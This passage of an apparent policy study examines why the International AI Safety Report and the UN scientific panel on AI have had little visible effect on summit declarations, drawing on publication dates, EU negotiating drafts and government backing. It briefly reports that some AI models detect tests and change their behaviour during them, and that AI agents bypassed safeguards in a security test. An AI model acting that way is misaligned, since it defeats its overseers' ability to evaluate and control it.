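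The report of France's national AI commission seems to have had much more influence on the summit than the International AI Safety Report. Anne Bouverot, who led the preparations, had called for three initiatives that the commission also recommended. They were a €500 million fund for public interest AI, a scheme to help pay for computing in developing countries, and a world AI organisation that would set binding standards. These proposals partly succeeded. The signatories announced a "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator", but they did not create a world AI organisation or adopt binding standards. It probably helped that Bouverot was running the summit.

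The Paris summit dismayed observers who cared about safety. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the organisers had "relegated" discussion of the report "to a back room". Researchers working on security threats presented in hotels around the city. Banners in the main hall advertised "AI Science, not Science Fiction", according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. These accounts come from people who lost the argument over the summit's priorities, but a more neutral one supports their main point. *AI Action Summit Report*, from the UN-run programme AI for Good, found the safety report "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit that preferred "tools not rules". It also recorded a former Chinese ambassador's complaint that the safety report was too long to read.

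### Who refused to sign in Paris

The United States and Britain refused to endorse the Paris statement. A British spokesperson said that it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did too little on national security. The US administration's reasons are less clear. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in *The Times* that American officials had insisted on a text with no reference to existential risk, AI's environmental impacts or the UN. He adds that many observers attributed the US refusal to the statement's language on diversity and inclusion. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

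In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, the forecaster Wildeford counted four other Bletchley signatories missing from the Paris list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. He was glad the two big powers stayed out, and he blamed the drafters for dropping the risks of misuse and loss of control that France had recognised at Bletchley. His complaint is consistent with Britain's explanation that the statement was too weak on security, but not with Vance's speech, which suggested that the United States thought it was too close to global regulation. Citing the International AI Safety Report would probably not have satisfied both countries.

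Signatory lists for the statement differ. Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) lists Estonia twice, omits Cambodia, and includes universities, consumer groups and the AI company Hugging Face. Counting those organisations as endorsers gives a larger and much less meaningful total than the 58 countries.

### New Delhi: "security aspects"

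By February 2026 the report had a new edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and a prominent place in the summit programme. Kanishka Narayan, a British minister, wrote in a foreword that the summit would showcase it, and Bengio presented it in New Delhi. Its findings were more alarming than the previous year's. An AI agent had placed in the top 5% of teams in a major cybersecurity competition, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Some models could also detect tests and behave differently during them, which makes safety tests less reliable.

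None of this reached the New Delhi declaration. The final text, on the website of India's Ministry of External Affairs, does not mention the report or contain the words "safety" or "risk". The nearest passage is half a sentence in a section on secure and trusted AI, where the signatories noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". At Bletchley, governments had affirmed that deepening their understanding of AI's potential risks was "especially urgent". The New Delhi wording looks like a diluted copy of this, so the drafters apparently had the Bletchley Declaration in mind.

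The phrase "shared understanding" also carried over from Bletchley, where it referred to the science of AI risks, to New Delhi, where it referred to how AI "could be made to serve humanity". The New Delhi signatories also recognised a Trusted AI Commons, a platform that collects benchmarks, tools and best practices. The International AI Safety Report discusses such methods at length, but so does nearly everyone who works on testing AI.

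The New Delhi Declaration has less content than earlier summit declarations but more signatories. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 endorsers two days after the text was adopted, and the ministry's list has since grown to 92, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, only Nigeria and Turkey are missing.

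The declaration's wording helps to explain why the United States joined. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), by staff of the Washington think tank Brookings who attended the summit, links the American endorsement to the references to voluntary and non-binding cooperation. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in about two pages. The declaration also leaves out the UN, existential risk and diversity, although it acknowledges AI's demands on energy and natural resources. The United States had declined to back the 2026 International AI Safety Report, so it might not have signed if India had included a sentence praising the report.

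Britain's endorsement is harder to reconcile with the reasons its officials gave for refusing to sign the Paris statement a year earlier. The New Delhi text has less about global governance than the Paris statement and nothing about national security. Either Britain had lowered its standards for these declarations, or its stated objections in Paris were only part of its reason.

### Why the hosts changed the subject

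Each host chose its summit's purpose. Britain invited about 150 people to Bletchley and listed a shared understanding of frontier risks as its first objective. South Korea, which co-chaired the next meeting with Britain, gave safety, innovation and inclusivity equal priority. France renamed the event the AI Action Summit, and President Emmanuel Macron used it to announce €109 billion of private investment in French AI. India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit and opened it to 300,000 people. Brookings described it as more of a trade show than a policy conference.

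Kraus shows that the change of American president in January 2025 cannot be the whole explanation. France was already planning its Action Summit before Donald Trump won the election. In late 2023 it had joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding EU rules on general-purpose models, about 18 months after proposing to extend the EU's AI Act to cover them. In between, the French start-up Mistral raised €105 million, and one of its co-founders, a former French minister, warned that heavy compliance costs could kill the company. Kraus also points to competition with China, lobbying by larger companies and the growing evidence that AI was useful and profitable.

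India had different reasons. Only a handful of countries build frontier models, and many other governments worry less about losing control of AI than about never getting access to it. For them, a declaration about affordable computing, local languages and skills is more relevant than one about rogue models. The topics that some participants at Bletchley had wanted to put first were likely to gain ground as the summits grew from 28 countries to more than 90.

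Even Britain adapted, announcing its plans for the summit under a headline about growth, jobs and public services three days before the New Delhi declaration. The UK Government's *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth* (2026) promised support for AI in 40 African languages and a computing hub in Cape Town. In Kingdon's terms, the politics stream had moved away from the report while the problem stream was getting stronger.

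### Did the report lose influence or find other readers?

The simplest reading is that the report lost influence. Leaders in Seoul promised to use it, but the declaration two summits later did not mention it, even though both of the later hosts had signed a foreword to it. In 2025, the European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* also contrasted the finished report with a declaration that made no substantial commitments on safety.

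This reading assumes, however, that the report once had substantial influence on the summits. The evidence for that is one paragraph in an annex and an unenthusiastic mention in a ministerial statement. Governments did not rely on the report to describe the risks they discussed at Bletchley and Seoul, and when they stopped describing those risks, they stopped mentioning the report too. If they had only stopped trusting Bengio and his co-writers, they would probably have kept discussing frontier risks and cited someone else. Instead, governments discussed the whole subject less, and not only at the AI summits. Kraus found that the G7 leaders' 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety".

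Some evidence supports the more hopeful reading that the report's audience moved from summits to agencies and legislatures. Brookings concluded that safety work continues in practice through testing and standards. The American AI safety institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, still convenes the international network of institutes. Kraus lists joint testing by several institutes and new AI laws in California, Texas and Utah among the exceptions to the general retreat.

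All this shows that safety work continued, but not that the International AI Safety Report contributed to it, since the first institutes are older than the report. Specialists in government, some of whom sat on the Expert Advisory Panel, were always among its readers, while heads of government stopped reading it. It is impossible to tell from summit declarations whether legislators started reading it.

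The declarations also reflect the host's priorities more than those of the other countries that sign. They follow the host's own documents most closely, such as the British discussion paper at Bletchley and the French commission's proposals in Paris. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that host-driven agendas and an improvised secretariat limit the summits' long-term effect on policy. They propose a more durable secretariat, separate tracks for broad participation and frontier AI, and technical meetings alongside the main event. Bengio co-wrote the paper and so has a stake in its conclusions, but the record since Seoul supports the diagnosis.

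Ó hÉigeartaigh recommended nearly the opposite after Paris. He thought steering the summits back to extreme risks would be a mistake, because mixing those risks with development and inclusion would produce a confused text that satisfied nobody. He wanted dedicated channels for security risks, built around the institutes that test models. If governments took his advice, the report could disappear from summit declarations without losing its most important readers.

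The Geneva summit in June 2027 will be a better test of the report's influence than New Delhi was. The Swiss government has appointed the physicist Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the CERN laboratory until 2025, as its delegate, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications. She will help to shape the summit's scientific direction. If the Geneva text discusses frontier risks again but doesn't mention the report, that would be much stronger evidence of lost influence than the report's absence from the New Delhi text, because governments in New Delhi avoided the whole subject.

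## Does it matter when a report comes out?

Summit declarations rarely mention the International AI Safety Report, perhaps partly because every edition came out too late. Diplomats finish most of a declaration before the heads of government arrive, so a report that appears in the last fortnight has little chance of changing it. The dates partly support this. But the only edition that governments mentioned was the one published closest to its summit, so lateness can't be the full explanation.

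### Publication dates and summit dates

The organisers timed each edition for a summit. On 17 May 2024, the UK Government's press release for the interim edition, *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, announced that the findings would inform the Seoul summit "next week". Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, promised that Bengio's work would play "a substantial role" in the discussions there. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) presented the first full edition as material for the Paris summit, and the launch release that AAP carried presented the second edition as material for the New Delhi summit.

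| Summit | Edition came out | Summit dates | Gap | State of the text when the edition came out | Report named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul | 17 May 2024 | 21–22 May 2024 | 4 days | EU states had held "final versions" for four days | Yes |
| Paris | 29 January 2025 | 10–11 February 2025 | 12 days | EU states had discussed two drafts | No |
| New Delhi | 3 February 2026 | 18–19 February 2026 | 15 days | Unclear; a revised draft followed a week later | No |

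The order in the last column is probably the reverse of what we would see if a longer gap gave a report more influence. But three summits are too few to establish a pattern, and they differed in much more than timing.

The UN scientific panel also released its preliminary report the week before the Global Dialogue in Geneva. Benaich's State of AI Report comes out each autumn and isn't timed to a summit, so he can make what he called "revisions right up to the last minute".

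### What the drafts show

The EU's records are the best evidence of when negotiators settled these texts. The European Commission cannot endorse even a non-binding declaration for the EU until the member states' governments agree to it in the Council of the EU, which dates its documents carefully.

The Commission showed member states drafts of all three Seoul summit texts on 8 May 2024 and invited written comments. On 13 May, four days before the interim edition came out, it submitted what the Council of the European Union's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement* (2024) calls the "final versions". The process was hurried because the Commission had learned late that the hosts wanted governments to sign texts. Negotiators could still adjust the wording afterwards, as long as they did not change the substance of the EU's positions.

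The Paris negotiations started before the report came out. The Council authorised the Commission to negotiate on 2 December 2024, three days before Bengio's team finished writing the first full edition. Member states then discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January, according to the Council of the European Union (2025). The report came out on 29 January, two days before the last of those discussions.

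The AI news site Transformer obtained a draft dated 30 January and printed it in full in *Leaked*. The draft does not mention the report, although governments could still have added a reference. Austria sent comments on the draft on 31 January (Austrian Parliament, 2025). The Commission submitted the final version on 4 February, and the member states finished approving it at 7:09 p.m. on 6 February.

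Very little changed in that last week. The version that the Council of the EU circulated on 7 February replaces a sentence that took note of discussions in other forums with a more specific one about mapping existing areas of AI governance. It also has a footnote, absent from the draft as Transformer printed it, that limits the statement to civilian uses of AI. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records one reservation, from Italy, which wanted more details before deciding whether to join the summit's platform for public interest AI. Governments did make late changes on matters they cared about, but apparently none cared enough about the safety report to have a sentence about it added.

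There is less evidence for New Delhi. The negotiators had largely finished by 10 February 2026, when the Council of the EU circulated a near-final draft. It is unclear how far they had got a week earlier, when the second edition came out.

The Bletchley dates fit the same pattern. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2023) records that EU member states began approving the declaration on 27 October 2023 and finished on 30 October. The British discussion paper on frontier risks had come out only two days before they began, so other governments had almost no time to learn from it.

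### Officials did not have to wait for publication

The drafts show that the report was published too late to shape the texts, but governments had already learned what the scientists had found. The Expert Advisory Panel read the report in draft, and Bengio lists Guillaume Avrin of France's National Coordination for Artificial Intelligence as a panel member for the first full edition. French and Indian ministers also contributed forewords, so both governments knew roughly when a report would come out and what kind of material it would contain.

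Summit drafters could have cited older editions of the International AI Safety Report for the science on AI risk. The interim edition had been public for eight months when EU states saw the first Paris draft in January 2025, and Indian officials had the first full edition for a year before their summit.

Publishing early could still help a government that already wants tougher wording, because its delegates can quote a published report to other delegations but not a confidential draft. On this view, the Paris edition needed to come out before the first drafts circulated, and it nearly did. The British press release of May 2024 gave the end of that year as the expected date for the final report. If the team had kept to that date, delegates would have had at least two weeks with the report before their meeting on 14 January. Instead, they had two days before their last meeting to read 229 pages,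 not counting references.

An earlier date might have produced a polite mention, but it is hard to believe it would have produced more, given the host's views. Transformer reported that Bouverot, the summit's chief organiser, had recently dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and said there was no evidence for them. She probably held the same view in December.

### Why Seoul noted the report anyway

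The Seoul ministers could have noted the interim edition's publication without anyone having read it. The Austrian Parliament's *Information from the Commission to the Council and request for endorsement* (2024) lists the three Seoul texts, all dated 13 May, under their summit titles, but marks them as restricted, so the wording on that date is not public. The drafters either had already included the sentence, before the interim edition came out, or added it in the days that followed. Either way, it looks like an acknowledgement that the scientists had delivered what governments had asked for at Bletchley.

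Britain had good reason to want that acknowledgement because it sponsored the report and co-hosted the summit. In the text published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the paragraph noting the report directly follows one commending South Korea and Britain as co-chairs. British officials could write the sentence in advance because their own government had set the publication date.

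The leaders' promise in the Statement of Intent to use assessments such as the report is harder to explain as courtesy. But the statement was about cooperation between AI safety institutes, the first of which Britain had set up, so a line about shared scientific assessments would have belonged there whether the interim edition came out in May or in March.

Britain had no such role at either of the next two summits, and France and India co-chaired the one in Paris. It is impossible to tell from Seoul alone whether the British role or the summit's focus on safety mattered more, because both were present there. Neither factor depended on how long the report had been out.

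### The evidence cut-off

A report with a fixed launch date also needs an evidence cut-off, a date after which no new findings are added, so that reviewers can read all of its findings before launch. According to Bengio and colleagues, outside specialists read early drafts of the 2026 edition. The Expert Advisory Panel, a group of senior scientists, then read a combined draft, along with reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers decided which comments to accept.

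Writing on the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report ended on 5 December 2024, 55 days before publication and 67 days before the Paris summit opened. The second edition used evidence published before December 2025, so its newest material was about nine weeks old at publication and eleven weeks old when leaders met in New Delhi.

A gap of nine weeks matters little in a quiet period. Bengio and colleagues estimated that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. If that growth was steady, the length of task agents could complete would increase by about a fifth in nine weeks, an error a policymaker could safely ignore.

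Progress is not always steady, however, and the timing of the first edition was unlucky. After the writing ended, OpenAI announced early test results for a new model, o3, which did much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. Bengio said that o3 made a breakthrough on a reasoning test that he had until recently thought out of reach.

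The team did not reopen the text. Bengio instead added a "Chair's note" at the front, telling readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the team wrote its risk assessments. Unlike the rest of the report, the note is in the first person and carries only the chair's authority. The most recent and most striking evidence in the document had therefore received the least review, and readers had to work out for themselves which chapters it affected.

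Another month of writing would have let the team discuss o3's test scores at greater length, but not learn whether the model made cyberattacks or biological weapons easier. OpenAI had published the scores but had not released the model, and Bengio wrote that there was no public information about what o3 could do in the real world. The company's release schedule and the slowness of testing delayed that information.

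The other late development was the release of R1, a low-cost model that reasoned well, by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. Bengio mentioned it in one sentence of his note, as a sign that researchers were making this kind of reasoning cheaper. On 27 January, two days before the report's launch, the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value because of worries about DeepSeek. The report had to compete for press coverage that week with one of the biggest business stories of the year.

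The competition may not have been entirely harmful, because DeepSeek had put AI on front pages and the report had a section on the risks of models that anyone can download, such as R1. But the obvious question in Paris was what cheap, capable Chinese models meant for everyone else. The report could not offer much of an answer because writing had stopped in early December.

### The two updates of 2025

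The year between editions is a bigger problem than the cut-off. By the autumn of 2025, the newest evidence in the January edition was more than ten months old. Bengio's team responded with two shorter Key Updates. PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) explains that the field moves too quickly for a single annual report.

The first update, on 15 October, covered capabilities and their implications for risk, according to the Australian Government's *First key update* (2025). Its subjects included models that alter their answers when they are being tested. In AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, Bengio called the update a snapshot that would give decision-makers the most current scientific information. The second, on 25 November, covered technical safeguards and risk management, according to the Australian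 Government's *Second key update* (2025). The Australian pages credit the country's member of the Expert Advisory Panel and several outside organisations, so the team seems to have kept some outside review despite the quicker schedule.

The updates also provide a rough test of whether the declarations leave out the report because it came out too late. They were published 126 and 85 days before the New Delhi summit, while EU negotiators got their mandate for the Paris summit 70 days before it. Unless India began drafting unusually early, its officials had recent, fairly short summaries of the evidence on risks and possible safeguards before serious negotiations started. The declaration shows no sign of either update.

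Timing may still matter. The updates had no summit launch, and a short paper in October may have attracted fewer readers than the full edition. But it is difficult to argue that the New Delhi text would have been different if the science had arrived sooner.

The team published nothing for more than eight months after January 2025, then published three documents in sixteen weeks. Australian government pages revised in June 2026 still describe the updates as the first and second of two. A team worried mainly about stale evidence would have published at least one of them in the spring or summer. The UN scientific panel has been a little more flexible. In September 2026, less than three months after its preliminary report, it warned about AI agents that had bypassed safeguards in a security test (IBTimes UK, *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls*,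 2026).

### Press attention and influence on a text

A report launched just before a summit might get into the news, but it is less likely to influence the declaration, because journalists become interested in a summit at about the time its negotiators stop accepting new ideas. A report released early enough to shape the declaration will therefore tend to get less coverage.

Most of the evidence on press attention concerns what organisers expected. They mentioned the coming summit in every launch announcement and got the report onto the programme. The UK Government records presentations of the interim edition in Seoul and of the first full edition in Paris. The 2026 launch also brought interviews in which the summit was a natural topic. None of this shows that the same report would have had less coverage in a month without a summit, and the DeepSeek episode shows that a date chosen long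 in advance can turn out badly. Comparing coverage of the full editions with coverage of the two updates would be a reasonable first test, although the updates were shorter and probably less newsworthy anyway.

The evidence on the declarations is better because dated drafts exist, and it gives little support to the idea that release dates matter. Governments mentioned the edition with the least lead time. They did not mention one that came out while the text was still open to small changes, or another that followed two well-timed updates. The climate panel's 1.5 °C report came out two months before the Katowice conference, which did not clearly welcome it either.

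Bengio may not have been trying to influence the declaration. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview for the launch of the second edition, he said he did not expect treaties from New Delhi. He hoped for conversations, and thought that summits help countries to coordinate informally. A launch two weeks ahead suits that purpose, because ministers' advisers have time to read the summary and the findings are still fresh when people talk informally at the summit. But informal coordination leaves little record, so it is much harder to tell whether the timing worked.

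### The calendar for 2027

The Geneva summit will break the usual schedule because it takes place in June. If a third edition appears in early February, as the second did, it will come out about four and a half months before governments meet. Swiss officials would be the first hosts to have the current edition well before the final weeks of negotiation. But the edition's newest evidence would be more than six months old by the summit, and the UN scientific panel's next annual report, due by May, would probably be more up to date.

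Bengio's team could publish another short update in the spring to cover the difference, or hold the whole edition back until May or June. If it waited, the evidence would be fresh, but the delegates would be in much the same position as those in Seoul, who received the report after the Commission had circulated the final text.

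## What does backing by governments or the UN add?

Release dates explain little about which reports governments use, so the institutions behind the reports may matter more. Governments back both of the main international assessments. Britain runs the International AI Safety Report and invites other countries to nominate advisers, while the UN General Assembly created the UN scientific panel by resolution and appoints its members. UN backing guarantees the panel a hearing every year and has brought it goodwill from countries that build no frontier models. It has not yet brought agreement with the panel's central warning, and it exposed the panel to disputes between states before the members had written anything.

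### What "backed by" means

In the launch release that AAP carried in February 2026, the organisers of the International AI Safety Report wrote that it had the backing of its Expert Advisory Panel, whose members were nominated by countries and international organisations. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* page on Bengio's website, 29 nations, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated one member. The organisers' wording is more careful than the common description of the report as backed by about 30 countries.

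A government commits itself to very little by nominating someone. Bengio and colleagues state that the nominees gave "technical feedback only". They add in a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, who has ultimate responsibility for it, or of the governments that supported it. So a country can back the report and reject its findings without contradicting itself. By contrast, government delegates to the climate panel are present while its text is approved line by line.

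Britain's backing is more tangible. Nine of the 14 secretariat staff named in the 2026 edition work for the AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the contact address for readers is at that department. The British government therefore bears much of the cost of running the project. Its support has survived a change of governing party, since a Conservative minister launched the interim edition in 2024 and a Labour minister wrote a foreword in 2026. But the project relies heavily on this one sponsor, and a later British government could lose interest.

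Forewords are a third kind of backing, and they let ministers describe the subject in their own way. Vaishnaw, the Indian minister, called safety and security critical priorities in his, but he also tied AI safety to inclusion and to fair access to computing power and data. The New Delhi Declaration was closer to those themes than to anything the scientists had written.

### Why the United States declined

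When the second full edition came out, Bengio confirmed that the US government had declined to back it. The US had a representative on the Expert Advisory Panel for the first edition, and American officials had commented on earlier drafts of the second. The Department of Commerce did not reply to a reporter who asked why the US had declined.

The decision was less of a reversal than it appears. The first full edition came out only nine days after Donald Trump's inauguration, so nearly all the American support for it had come from the Biden administration. The 2026 edition was the first that Trump's officials had a real chance to accept or refuse.

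American officials may have disliked the contents. The 2026 edition no longer covered bias or environmental impacts, but it still had a section on loss of control, which is close to the existential risk they reportedly wanted to keep out of the Paris text.

Alternatively, the administration may simply have been pulling out of international arrangements. In January 2026 the United States left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. Later that winter Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, told the New Delhi summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI" (Common Dreams, 2026). The report recommends no policies and has no governing power, so this would be an odd reason to refuse it, but officials who distrust international bodies may not care much about the difference between a report and governance.

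Other American decisions that month fit this second explanation better. On 12 February the United States voted against the UN scientific panel, which had published nothing, so it must have been objecting to the institution. Within days it endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which is voluntary. Still, the officials had read drafts of the International AI Safety Report and could have disliked both its contents and the idea of an international assessment.

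The refusal had little effect on the text, because American AI companies still reviewed drafts and many of the writers work at American universities. But the organisers could no longer say that every country with leading AI companies had taken part, and American officials had one less reason to feel any obligation towards the result. China, which is often described as the main obstacle to cooperation on AI, stayed on the list.

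### From an advisory report to a UN panel

The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence first met on 27 October 2023, five days before Britain's Bletchley summit. Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed such a group in 2020. The body published an interim report in December 2023 and its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), nine months later. By its own count, its call for experts drew more than 1,800 nominees from 128 countries, and its members consulted more than 2,000 people.

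Unlike Bengio's team, the members had the job of recommending things. They described the result as a majority consensus, which meant that no member had to endorse every point. *Governing AI for Humanity* contains seven recommendations:

1. an international scientific panel on AI
2. a policy dialogue on AI governance
3. an exchange for AI standards
4. a network to develop countries' capacity
5. a global fund for AI
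6. a global framework for AI data
7. an AI office within the UN Secretariat

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact by consensus on 22 September 2024, committing to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue. On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly created both without a vote in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

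This is the clearest case so far of a report leading to an institution, the fourth rung on the ladder of uptake. The two new bodies have names close to those in the first two recommendations. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the panel "the direct product" of the advisory body's recommendation.

The advisory body's press release, *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024), is dated 19 September 2024, three days before leaders adopted the Compact. Negotiating an agreement among nearly 200 countries takes longer than that, so the final report came too late to inspire the Compact's AI provisions. The interim report and the consultations that followed it are much more likely to have done so. Guterres had also set up the body specifically to recommend forms of international governance, so he presumably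 hoped for some new arrangement before the experts met. Researchers were proposing an "IPCC for AI" at about the same time.

Governments were also selective, and Resolution 79/325 covers only the first two recommendations, a panel of unpaid experts and a non-binding annual meeting. Both are cheap, whereas a global fund needs donors and a data framework might constrain powerful companies. The advisory body probably influenced the form of government action more than how much governments were willing to do.

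### The vote on the panel's members

The Trump administration did not block the resolution in August 2025, but six months later it opposed the appointment of the panel's 40 members. Guterres had proposed a single list, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies. The United States asked for a recorded vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, 117 countries voted in favour on 12 February 2026, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 members of the Assembly did not vote.

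The American representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the organisation to stick to peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. Newsday reported that the United States also refused to cede authority to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and thought the UN had chosen the panel's members in a non-transparent way. The panel can only assess research and has no authority over anyone, so the objection about ceding authority makes more sense as a worry about what the panel and the dialogue might become. The UN could address the objection about transparency by publishing more about how it narrowed 2,600 candidates to 40.

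Ukraine had a narrower complaint. It supported the panel and had joined an EU statement welcoming it, but it objected to the Russian expert, Andrei Neznamov, because of what it described as his close links to Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank. The Assembly was voting on the whole list, so Ukraine could not reject him without withholding support from the other 39.

The countries that voted yes had different hopes for the panel. Britain's representative wanted its members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports and handling disagreements. China's wanted them to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries to develop and use AI themselves, as a "core issue". Several delegations regretted that there had been a vote.

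The vote also shows an advantage of the General Assembly over the climate panel, where a handful of governments can block a decision. The United States, which has the world's most powerful AI industry, objected strongly in the Assembly, but the AI panel went ahead that afternoon with two American members.

### The panel's warning and the Geneva dialogue

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the appointments. The report's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. Bengio, one of the co-chairs, went further in his own remarks. Xinhua quoted him as saying that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or when used maliciously. In *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*,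 a news item from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, he said that "concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests" were largely setting the speed and direction of AI.

Five days later, the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva. CADE, a civil society alliance, reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The panel presented its findings in plenary. The United States took part despite its vote in February, but only at working level, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. A White House adviser spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. The EU's representative asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline, which was roughly what the panel was offering.

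The two diplomats who chaired the meeting, from El Salvador and Estonia, published their summary in September. It lists four areas in which they saw views converging, which the UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page from the UN's technology office, sets out in full:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks and that countries build capacity as well as gaining access.
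- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Governments and developers must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, so countries need to cooperate on inclusive and interoperable approaches, and the UN is a good place to do it.

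None of the four points mentions the panel or addresses its warning that safeguards are falling behind. The closest is the phrase about weighing opportunities against risks, an idea that was common long before the panel existed.

The omission is more striking because safety was on the meeting's programme. The United Nations had proposed four themes for the Dialogue: opportunities, divides, human rights, and a combined theme of "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" and the compatibility of different countries' approaches. The first three areas of convergence correspond closely to the first three themes. The co-chairs kept the compatibility of approaches from the fourth theme but dropped safety.

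Participants had discussed safety, and the United Nations' recording of that session, *Thematic discussion 3*, lasts nearly three hours. According to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a critical assessment from a coalition that works on free expression and privacy, people in Geneva acknowledged the gap between what AI can do and how well anyone can manage its risks. Civil society groups had asked the co-chairs to go much further. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* lists the red lines they wanted, such as bans on social scoring and on AI that worsens chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

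So the warning probably came up in the discussion but did not make the list of agreed points. The co-chairs did not necessarily disagree with it, but they were reporting where views converged. A claim that safeguards are failing implies that somebody should slow down or spend more, which the American delegation, for one, was unlikely to accept. *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, notes that keeping every member state on board took careful political work, even in designing the themes. The co-chairs wrote that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance.

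The Geneva co-chairs had about two months with the panel's report before their summary appeared, so timing is no excuse here, though it might have been in Paris. They also wrote the summary themselves and did not have to negotiate every phrase with 163 delegations.

Rebecca Finlay, who co-led the session on safe and secure AI, was still arguing that month that the roadmap for dealing with AI's risks "is already in our hands." Her commentary, *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), appeared in a business magazine.

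The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will be a harder test. Its co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, have to hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. Those will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. This will be the first time governments negotiate a UN text with the panel's findings available to them. If that text also omits the warning about safeguards, it will be much harder to attribute the omission to the Dialogue's format.

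### What the UN's backing buys

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | British statement as summit chair, November 2023 | General Assembly resolution, August 2025 |
| Role of governments | 29 countries nominated advisers for the 2026 edition | 117 countries voted to appoint the members |
| Time from mandate to first publication | Six and a half months | Ten months |
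| Guaranteed audience | None; each summit host decides | Every Global Dialogue |
| Scope in 2026 | Emerging risks at the frontier | Seven domains |
| US position in February 2026 | Declined to back it | Voted against it |

The UN panel must present its findings at every Global Dialogue, regardless of who chairs it or whether the host likes the subject. Bengio's other team, by contrast, has to win over a new host for each summit. The panel's co-chairs also briefed the General Assembly in June 2026, before its report came out.

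UN backing also gives the panel standing among countries with little or no AI industry. Only three African countries (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) nominated advisers for the 2026 International AI Safety Report, whereas every African country is a member of the General Assembly. In February the Group of 77 (2026), the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, said that impartial scientific guidance would help its members manage risks and design their own policies. Without such guidance, a government with no testing institute has few ways to check what a company tells it. The panel has also published its executive summary in all six official UN languages, which makes it easier for more of those countries' officials to use.

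These are gains in what Cash and colleagues call legitimacy. A Kenyan or Uruguayan minister who wants to dismiss the International AI Safety Report can call it a British project, with some justification. That is harder to say about a panel the minister's own government voted for.

The third advantage is permanence. The members' terms run until 11 February 2029, so the Assembly does not have to fill all 40 seats again until a few weeks after the current American presidential term ends. Abolishing the panel before then would probably take another Assembly vote. The International AI Safety Report has depended on goodwill, which has so far been enough to keep it going.

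### What it costs

The most obvious drawback is that UN backing exposes a panel to disputes that have little to do with AI. Bengio's secretariat can accept nominees from Ukraine, Israel, Saudi Arabia and China because nobody votes on them. The General Assembly had to vote, which gave its members an occasion to argue about Russian banks, American sovereignty and the proper business of the UN. The United States will presumably go on treating the panel as part of a system it rejects. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026), a September commentary, contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping. An isolated government can still be the most important one, because most of the companies with the strongest models are American, and a panel that warns about their safeguards needs their evidence and perhaps eventually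 their government's willingness to act.

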